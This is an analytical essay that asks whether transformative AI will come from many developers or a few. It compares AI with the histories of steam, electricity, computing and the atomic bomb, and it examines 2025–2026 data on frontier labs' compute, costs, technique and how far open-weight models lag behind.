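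Old factories were the main reason for the delay. A plant with shafts and belts that still worked wasn't worth tearing down, and an owner who only added motors to it got few of the benefits. The price of electricity also fell slowly at first, by 1.3 percent a year after inflation between 1892 and 1902, compared with about 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms could build single-story plants designed for electric power.

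Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, as one would expect if a general-purpose technology was behind the surge. But David and Wright attribute the surge only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers strong reasons to organize work better and keep experienced staff. Electrification brought no comparable rise in long-term productivity in some other industrial countries, which also suggests that it wasn't enough on its own.

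Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity.

Delays like these reduce the value of being first. A company three years ahead of its rivals in making motors in 1890 could not have used that lead to dominate manufacturing, because the rivals had plenty of time to catch up during the decades customers needed to rebuild their factories.

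### Electricity and military power

A country might gain a lasting advantage from a technology even if no company does. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that this happened with electricity. They expect general-purpose technologies to preserve the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because an army or navy needs engineers, manufacturers and power systems as well as electrical devices, and has to draw most of these from the civilian economy. Earlier writers had suggested that because private firms develop these technologies and the fixed costs are fairly low, they spread quickly from leading countries to laggards and so should narrow the gap.

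Electricity had many military uses, including radio for coordinating fleets, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the aiming of guns. It also made civilian factories more productive, so they could make more weapons. These changes took decades to reach every branch of the armed forces. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was weak. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and unlike Britain's, its armed forces couldn't take full advantage of electrification.

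Russia and Britain differed in many other ways, so Ding and Dafoe also look at how well Russia kept pace in adopting submarines, a much narrower technology. They try to distinguish a weakness in Russia's electrical industry from a general weakness in adopting new weapons. A comparison of two countries still can't show how large an advantage electricity gave by itself, but it suggests that development can be widely distributed among companies while the military benefits go mainly to a few countries.

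### Computing

Several groups built early computers without much knowledge of one another. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable machine in Berlin in 1941. British engineers built Colossus in 1943 and early 1944 to help break German ciphers, and the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army by the end of 1945. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so few designers could learn from it. The Pennsylvania group's ideas spread much faster. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a report on the group's plans for a computer that would store its program in memory, and colleagues circulated the report. The University of Manchester ran a small machine of this kind in 1948, and Cambridge ran a more useful one in 1949. ENIAC's inventors received a broad patent in 1964, but a federal judge invalidated it in 1973.

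The transistor, by contrast, came from one laboratory. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented it in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but they are much smaller and more reliable. AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of American long-distance telephone facilities, and Bell Labs had applied for 166 patents connected with the transistor.

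In 1952 AT&T began to license these patents to any company that paid $25,000 in advance, about $245,000 in 2021 money. It also ran a nine-day course on how to make transistors. The number of licensees was 26 according to PBS, more than 30 according to Nagler and colleagues, and 40 according to the Computer History Museum's page *1952*. The licensees included giants such as General Electric, as well as Texas Instruments, which was then small. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a license in 1953, and its pocket radio later sold more than 1.5 million units.

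AT&T was generous with the transistor partly because the government had sued in 1949 to break up the company, and managers didn't want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices. Some Bell engineers also expected to learn from what others did with the transistor. Bell's exclusive hold on it lasted only about four years from the company's first patent application.

To find out whether the licenses made a difference, Nagler and colleagues compared how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents and how often they cited other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. Citations to the transistor patents jumped once licensing began, especially from other fields of technology, and young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. AT&T later cut the royalty from 5 percent of a transistor's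 price to 2 percent, with no further effect, so access and training seem to have mattered more than the royalty rate. The transistor may have had no real equivalent, which would make the matched patents a poor guide to what would have happened without licensing. However, a second test, which compared different fields' use of the same patents, gave similar results.

The antitrust case ended in 1956, when AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications. The agreement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that other companies' inventions building on these patents increased by 17 percent over the next five years. The increase was 32 percent for young and small companies and individual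 inventors, and about 6 percent for large, old companies.

In telephone equipment, however, they find no increase. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could now use AT&T's patents but still had hardly anyone to sell to. Regulators didn't clearly allow customers to attach other companies' devices until 1968, and the government didn't break up AT&T until 1984.

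The supply of whole computers became concentrated too. By the mid-1960s IBM had roughly 70 percent of the American market. The Justice Department sued it in 1969 for monopolizing the industry and dropped the case in 1982 after concluding that it had no merit. By then the market had changed. Hobbyists and small firms had created personal computers, including a kit called the Altair in 1975 and the Apple II in 1977. IBM entered this market in 1981 with a machine that used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Other manufacturers soon bought the same parts and sold compatible machines, and IBM lost control of its own design.

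Concentration then moved to the companies that supplied those parts. By the late 1990s, Microsoft's operating system ran on more than 90 percent of compatible personal computers. Software companies wrote mainly for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most software. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, and the courts found that it had illegally protected this monopoly, partly by obstructing the web browser Netscape.

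The internet had more dispersed origins. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain separately worked out how to send data in small packets, and the US Defense Department paid for the first network to use the idea on a large scale, starting in 1969. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, a European physics laboratory, and CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993.

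Users developed much of what made computers valuable. J. Lyons, a British company best known for its tea shops, built its own computer and was running office work on it by 1951. Dan Bricklin, a business student, and Bob Frankston, a programmer, created the first spreadsheet for personal computers. It went on sale in 1979 and gave many businesses their first reason to buy a personal computer.

Economists call such inventions by users "co-invention", and they can be expensive. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, revisits a survey of 86,879 American business sites in 2000. Sites in small towns were somewhat more likely than those in big cities to use email and web browsers, which took little skill and made distance matter less. Sites in big cities were more likely to use complicated internal systems, which needed experts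 to set up. The paper also describes research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years after adoption, when access to the technology was widespread, hospitals in places with few specialists in health technology still had substantially higher costs and little benefit from it.

### How well the pattern holds

Invention was widely spread across each technology as a whole, but less so within single steps. Newcomen's engine, the separate condenser and the transistor were each a large advance made by one person or team. But no person or team went on to make all the important advances in a technology. Watt opposed high-pressure steam, which became the basis of the Cornish engines. Edison had the first power stations, but they used direct current, and alternating current became the standard. Bell Labs kept inventing after the first transistor, and in 1959 it produced the type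 that is now the most widely manufactured device in history, but engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild worked out how to put whole circuits on a chip.

The three histories differ most in how concentrated supply was. After Watt's patent expired, no single firm controlled steam engines. Electric utilities kept their local monopolies because large power plants were cheaper to run and a second set of wires would have been wasteful. In computing, IBM and then Microsoft benefited from the need for machines and programs to work together. General-purpose technologies therefore often have concentrated supply, but not always.

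Legal rights and control over customers delayed competitors the longest. Watt's patent lasted 31 years and obstructed Hornblower for 19 of them. AT&T kept rivals out of most of the telephone equipment market for at least 12 years after it had to give away its patents. Knowing more than competitors rarely kept them out for that long, partly because engineers changed jobs and customers could see what worked. Colossus is an exception, but keeping it secret didn't give its owners a lasting lead, since others soon built better computers without it.

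None of these firms came close to a decisive strategic advantage, partly because each was subject to a government. Parliament decided how long Watt's patent would last, states regulated the utilities, and antitrust lawyers put pressure on AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. The transistor spread partly for political reasons, since AT&T might have licensed it on much worse terms if the company hadn't been in court.

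The choice of examples is also a problem. Steam, electricity and computing had many users, so it is unsurprising that they also had many developers. A list of the most powerful inventions, chosen regardless of how widely they spread, would also include the atomic bomb, which one government developed in secret.

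## Whether those technologies are a good guide to AI

Steam power, electricity and computing can help to forecast AI only if AI develops in a similar way. The argument from history runs like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies came from many contributors, none of whom stayed far ahead for long.
3. AI resembles those technologies in whatever kept their development spread out.
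4. So transformative AI will probably come from many contributors too.

People tend to leave the resemblance in step 3 unstated, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

AI is almost certainly a general-purpose technology, or soon will be. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that it is starting to become one. But the term "AI" is very broad. *Measuring artificial intelligence* compares four ways of identifying AI patents in American data. Depending on the method, 3 to 17 percent of all patents in 2019 counted as AI, and only 1.4 percent of the AI patents met all four definitions.

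If AI means the whole field, including its chips, data, learning methods and products, then a great many organizations have already contributed to it, and the argument is no longer a forecast. We do not yet know who will make the particular systems that transform the economy. A forecast about that single step in AI should rest on the record for single steps in other technologies, such as the transistor, and that record is more mixed.

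### Simultaneous invention

We have a good deal of evidence about single steps, and most of it favors distributed development. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more. Merton suspected that other scientists had also been working on many of the discoveries that seemed to have only one discoverer, because a scientist who sees a rival's result in print usually drops the work and never publishes it. The legal scholar Mark Lemley concludes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that almost every significant new technology was invented by independent teams at nearly the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent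 office on the same day in 1876.

The usual explanation is that inventors build on the same earlier work and respond to the same demand, so once the necessary parts exist, several people put them together. AI developers are in much the same position, since they read many of the same papers, hire from one another and buy similar chips.

Lists of simultaneous inventions can't show how common such inventions are, though, because their compilers went looking for examples. Merton's account of the exceptions is also hard to refute, since any lone discovery might be one that others had quietly abandoned. Some discoveries listed as simultaneous were years apart. A gap that long mattered little when a technology took decades to spread, but it could matter a great deal in AI. Most of Merton's cases also had only two or three discoverers, enough to prevent a monopoly but far fewer than a hundred comparable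 developers.

### AI as a normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives detailed reasons to expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal". They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organization. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones.

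Narayanan and Kapoor's best illustration compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for the next version. But each round had to be safe enough for public roads, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in many other fields, because organizations don't write down much of what they know and nobody can test drugs or economic policies as quickly as a program can play chess. They add that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, but hours of use are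 still a better measure than the number of users.

Almost all of this is about how fast AI will change the economy, not who will develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the point to AI that improves itself. A reader could accept all of this, including that adoption will be slow, and still expect one company to build all the best models. The machines that print the most advanced chips took decades to develop, for example, and for years the Dutch firm ASML has been the only company selling them.

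Slow diffusion indirectly helps the case for distributed development by giving followers time to catch up, as it did with electric motors. But this doesn't hold where the leader can use AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. A developer can use its own model for its own research, which is the use most likely to lengthen its lead, without having to persuade customers or rebuild old factories.

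The essay argues more directly about who can build AI in a passage on whether governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments couldn't, because many organizations publish their complete code, data and training methods, better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, and even the best models cost little for a rich company or a state. But they mention signs that the industry is becoming less open. They also worry that restrictive policies would leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would expose all of them, as happened with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. So they think policy could bring about concentration, and they don't take history as assurance that it won't happen.

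In November 2026 the two published a shorter statement with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). The three call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials take years, and the three want to find out whether testing could safely be made faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That is close to a forecast of dispersed access, but it leaves open who will have the best model and how far ahead of the widely available ones it will be.

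This evidence gives only limited support to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they assume the resemblance unless specific evidence tells against it. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but critical reading of their essay, finds that much of it depends on the prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to "break the mold of past technologies". Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that there is no useful reference class (a set of similar past cases) for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The two positions are consistent, because adoption might be reliably slow even if nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster. But if past technologies can't be used to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, there is some reason to doubt that they can be used to estimate the odds of a monopoly.

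### Where AI could depart from the pattern

Unlike steam engines, AI may come to do most of the work of designing better versions of itself, and of inventing other things. Crafts describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", and AI could be another such method. If it is, the first developer to have such AI might pull ahead in every field that depends on research.

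Computing is a partial precedent for AI that helps develop better AI. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and this didn't let any one chip company leave the others behind for good. But people still made most of the important decisions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) call the effect of generative AI on innovation "a crucial open question", and some evidence is starting to appear. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models recently made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because of help from AI (summarized in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

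Narayanan has replied to people who read such figures as signs of an intelligence explosion. He predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, but that people will still limit the pace because they will keep doing the ill-defined work between the tasks. He makes an exception for a fully closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. Such a loop could upset the balance, and he thinks it is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. So one of the main defenders of the normal view accepts that it might fail under the condition that worries people who expect concentrated development.

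AI models are also easier to copy than those technologies. A power company that wanted to serve another city had to build more wires, and each of Watt's engines needed its own castings and skilled fitters. A developer can copy a trained model very quickly and run as many copies as it has chips for. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the writer Dwarkesh Patel's proposal that Google might one day make a million copies of AI systems equivalent to its best engineers. This would let a leader expand very fast. Easy copying would also help a thief, because a stolen model works at once on suitable hardware, whereas someone who stole the drawings of a steam engine still had to build one. Whether easy copying concentrates AI therefore depends largely on how well developers can guard their weights and whether they want to.

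Earlier technologies also left much of the inventing to users, which is a large part of why their development was so spread out. One training run, by contrast, can produce a single model that translates, writes software and answers legal questions. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that language models have made translation products nearly trivial to build, but they answer that social media recommendation systems need something like a million lines of ordinary code besides the learned model. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2025. Salvaggio notes that in May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. If a model can do most of the work of adapting itself to a job, its developer needs fewer outside inventors.

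### Comparison with larger revolutions

Garfinkel suggests in his chapter that electricity may be too small a comparison. He accepts that general-purpose technologies usually change economies, politics and war gradually and unevenly, because many frictions slow them down. But he argues that AI could also be a revolutionary technology. If it eventually replaces human labor in most fields, the closest parallels would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

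Neither the agricultural nor the industrial revolution came from one organization. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, over thousands of years. Industrialization involved many competing firms, but it began in Britain, which kept a lead of decades over most of the world. Comparing AI to these larger revolutions instead of to electricity therefore makes a dominant country look more likely, but not a dominant company. This is weak evidence, because there are only two cases and both were far slower than most forecasts for AI.

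People can reasonably disagree about which technologies to compare AI with. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues for comparing it with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with computing for its continuity with earlier products. These comparisons suggest different answers about who will develop AI. A single government developed the first nuclear weapons, while computing had many inventors and a few dominant suppliers.

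### How often technologies jump ahead

A sudden jump is one way for a developer to get far ahead, so it helps to know how common jumps are. The research group AI Impacts asked the public for suggestions in 2015 and studied about 38 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the time it took to send a message across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put a trend more than a hundred years ahead of what past progress predicted, by a margin too clear to be explained by poor data. Five other clear jumps were of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 jumps were of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too uncertain for these jumps to mean much.

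About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so, as Grace points out, this figure is at best an upper limit for a trend picked at random. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without selecting for jumps and got about 24 percent. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps even 5 percent. He reasoned that people had already been working on AI for about sixty years, that he could see nothing in it comparable to new physics, and that a jump right around human level is a more specific event than a jump at some point in AI's history.

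Many of the jumps were in things that hardly anyone was trying to improve for their own sake. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun, from the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles up when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Counting jumps of all sizes, Grace found an average of 4.6 per trend for product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for other trends. AI companies are competing hard over general ability, so there should be fewer easy gains left for any one of them. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

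A jump doesn't guarantee a lead, either. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, several other teams were preparing to do the same. Aircraft had been improving for years, but their speed gave them no advantage over liners until they could cross the ocean without stopping. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, and the United States began launching its own that year. AI could cross a similar threshold, for example by becoming reliable enough to run a long research project without help. Rivals with nearly the same system would cross it soon afterwards.

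The growth rate also changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump may often start a period of faster progress, which is worrying because each month of lead would then be worth more.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the clearest historical case of concentrated development. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that Grace (2015) equated to something like 6,000 years of progress. One government built them, with some help from its allies, and nobody else had the weapon for four years.

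Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. Fission was newly discovered and releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time scientists realized that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a weak version. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that people give too much credit to the physics and too little to the work of producing enough uranium and plutonium. Another commenter disagreed, but most of the project's budget went to the plants that made these materials, which supports the first commenter's view.

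Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and physicists everywhere soon heard about it. During the war, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all looked into making a bomb, so it was a simultaneous invention until the work became expensive. The United States then pulled ahead because it was willing to pay for huge plants before anyone knew they would succeed, and because no enemy could bomb them. A private company would have had little reason to try. According to Grace, nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, and governments were the only possible customers.

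The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The American monopoly never amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and the Soviet Union kept its hold on eastern Europe throughout.

So far, frontier AI development resembles the Manhattan Project in its expense but in little else. Developers have known for years that more capable AI would be valuable. They also sell weaker systems, which fund stronger ones and show rivals what is possible. Nobody has made a discovery equivalent to fission, although the cheap brain-like method that Byrnes expects would come close. Still, a government could create some of the bomb's conditions by taking over the leading companies and stopping publication. A four-year lead might also be a much larger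 advantage in AI than it was with bombs. If capability doubled every year, the leader would be ahead by a factor of sixteen.

### How far the record should move an estimate

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to forecast from a few cases, starting with no idea whether development will be concentrated or distributed. It adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record and then takes the proportion. If steam, electricity and computing all count as distributed, the chance that AI will be distributed too is four in five, or 80 percent. Adding the atomic bomb as a concentrated case lowers the chance to four in six, or 67 percent, so one more case changes the forecast by 13 percentage points.

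Even 67 percent is too high. Economists picked the three distributed cases because they had so many uses, and the cases aren't independent, since electronic computers need electricity. The rule also assumes that AI belongs in the same class as the other technologies, which is disputed. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it does, and who would otherwise say 50 percent, should end up at about 58 percent, halfway between 50 and 67. A shift of roughly that size seems reasonable.

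Rob Bensinger, who has long worked on AI risk, would give such comparisons hardly any weight. He argued that the way to predict the impact of the first nuclear weapons was to think about the physics, and that studying the first steam engine or telescope would have been almost no help. That is good advice when the physics is known, but nobody has comparable equations for AI, so crude comparisons are still somewhat useful.

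The history of these technologies is fairly strong evidence against a lone team having an idea that nobody else has, because there are hundreds of known cases of simultaneous invention, including the idea of the atomic bomb. It is much weaker evidence against a long lead by two or three very rich developers, or by one government, because electricity and computing often had only a few dominant suppliers, and the state willing to pay for the bomb got it first. Direct evidence about AI, such as how close the leading developers are and what it costs to match them, should outweigh the analogy wherever the two conflict.

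## How concentrated AI development has been so far

Anthropic and OpenAI had the best models on the market at the start of December 2026, and Google was close behind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's newest public model scored 65, the highest of 74 models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second at about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

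These positions change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, Google had a model that scored 60. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design, finance and law, although it did badly at software engineering.

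### Who uses the computing power, and who owns it

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, has estimated how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and answering users' requests at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
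|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The companies' shares are close to evenly split, about as concentrated as those of 4.5 equal-sized companies. The largest share is less than three times the smallest.

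The table is a year old, and the two leading model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have been growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic has also rented a whole data center from SpaceXAI that has about half as much compute as SpaceXAI had in total at the end of 2025.

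The five frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. If their compute kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such fast growth can last.

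Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Anthropic rents computing power mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It is starting to lease its own data centers, partly to depend less on these suppliers. For now, the two companies with the best models don't have final control over the hardware they use, though Anthropic's contracts, some as long as twenty years, limit what a supplier could do to it.

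### What a place at the frontier costs

The most expensive training run on record as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* takes these estimates from Epoch AI's database. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Before the final training run of a frontier model, however, a developer has to run experiments, generate training data and train models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The paper also found that final runs took 23 percent of a $141 million budget at MiniMax and 12 percent of a $216 million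 budget at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

Companies that follow the leaders should be able to spend more of their budgets on final runs, because they can learn which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle it. Competing at the frontier still costs billions of dollars a year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites.

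Any given amount of training compute soon becomes affordable for many developers, though. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, about five times GPT-4's total. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. So most companies can afford to do what the leaders did two years ago, even though they can't afford to match them today.

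### Is there a secret ingredient?

Money can buy compute, but a developer might also lead because it knows something that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these explanations. They gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

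log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Using them keeps the equation from predicting scores above 100 percent. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which takes a model from 30 percent to about 49 percent, or from 80 percent to about 90. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures progress that the whole field shared. The developer term, or "secret sauce", is the same for all of one company's models, so it captures whatever that company does consistently better or worse than others. The remainder is everything particular to one model.

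Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Models from the last part of the sample have a period term 0.69 higher than models from the first part, so shared progress was worth as much as having about 7.5 times the compute. By the same calculation, small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developers to get the same results. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

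At the frontier, however, compute is the largest contributor to performance. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because Llama was more efficient for a Meta model than GPT-4.5 was for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues also split each model's own score into parts, and found that compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama's and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. They summarize this as 80 to 90 percent, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

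The conclusion is based on comparing the best model of 2023 with the best model of early 2025, and training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two. Competitors at any one time are much closer together. A threefold difference in compute, roughly the gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, adds less than 0.4 in log-odds, and good technique could easily outweigh that. So compute may determine which companies can compete at the frontier, and technique may determine which of them is ahead. The study includes too few models from the leading companies to show whose technique is best. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are each about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the uncertainty is so large that they might have no advantage at all.

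The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, also looks wrong. Companies don't publish the compute behind their closed models, so the study relies on outside estimates. By Denain and Wu's formula for converting operations into dollars, that run would have cost about $4.8 billion even near the low end of their assumptions. That is almost ten times their estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, including GPT-4.5's. If the true amount was a tenth as large, compute's part in the same equation would be 2.1 of the 2.5 instead of 2.9, still the largest part. Compute also came first when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates.

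Progress looks quite different below the frontier, where better technique cut the compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent by a factor of 50. But some of that technique consists of learning from other models, which Mertens and colleagues count as part of a developer's advantage. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest major-developer model to reach 15 percent, by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

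The study is also limited because it relies mainly on one test, though results on a mathematics test were similar. Most of the 809 models are modified versions of about 200 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 separate models would. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering and now lead the field. Including the ten in the data somewhat lowered the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on compute.

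Later figures also suggest that technique matters a good deal for reasoning models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. xAI used perhaps 86 times as many to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The two models effectively tied on Epoch AI's combined measure of capability, with Kimi scoring 148.2 and Grok 147.4.

### How many months the followers are behind

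Most estimates of the lead compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers are mostly followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and finds the day when a publicly sold closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* also gives lags for particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from METR's data on the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person takes. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

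| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
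| Epoch AI | Judging photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Semafor | Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months |

The estimates disagree partly because of timing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, when the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed. The lag grows every day until the next open-weight release, so a figure from release day will usually be lower than an average over several months.

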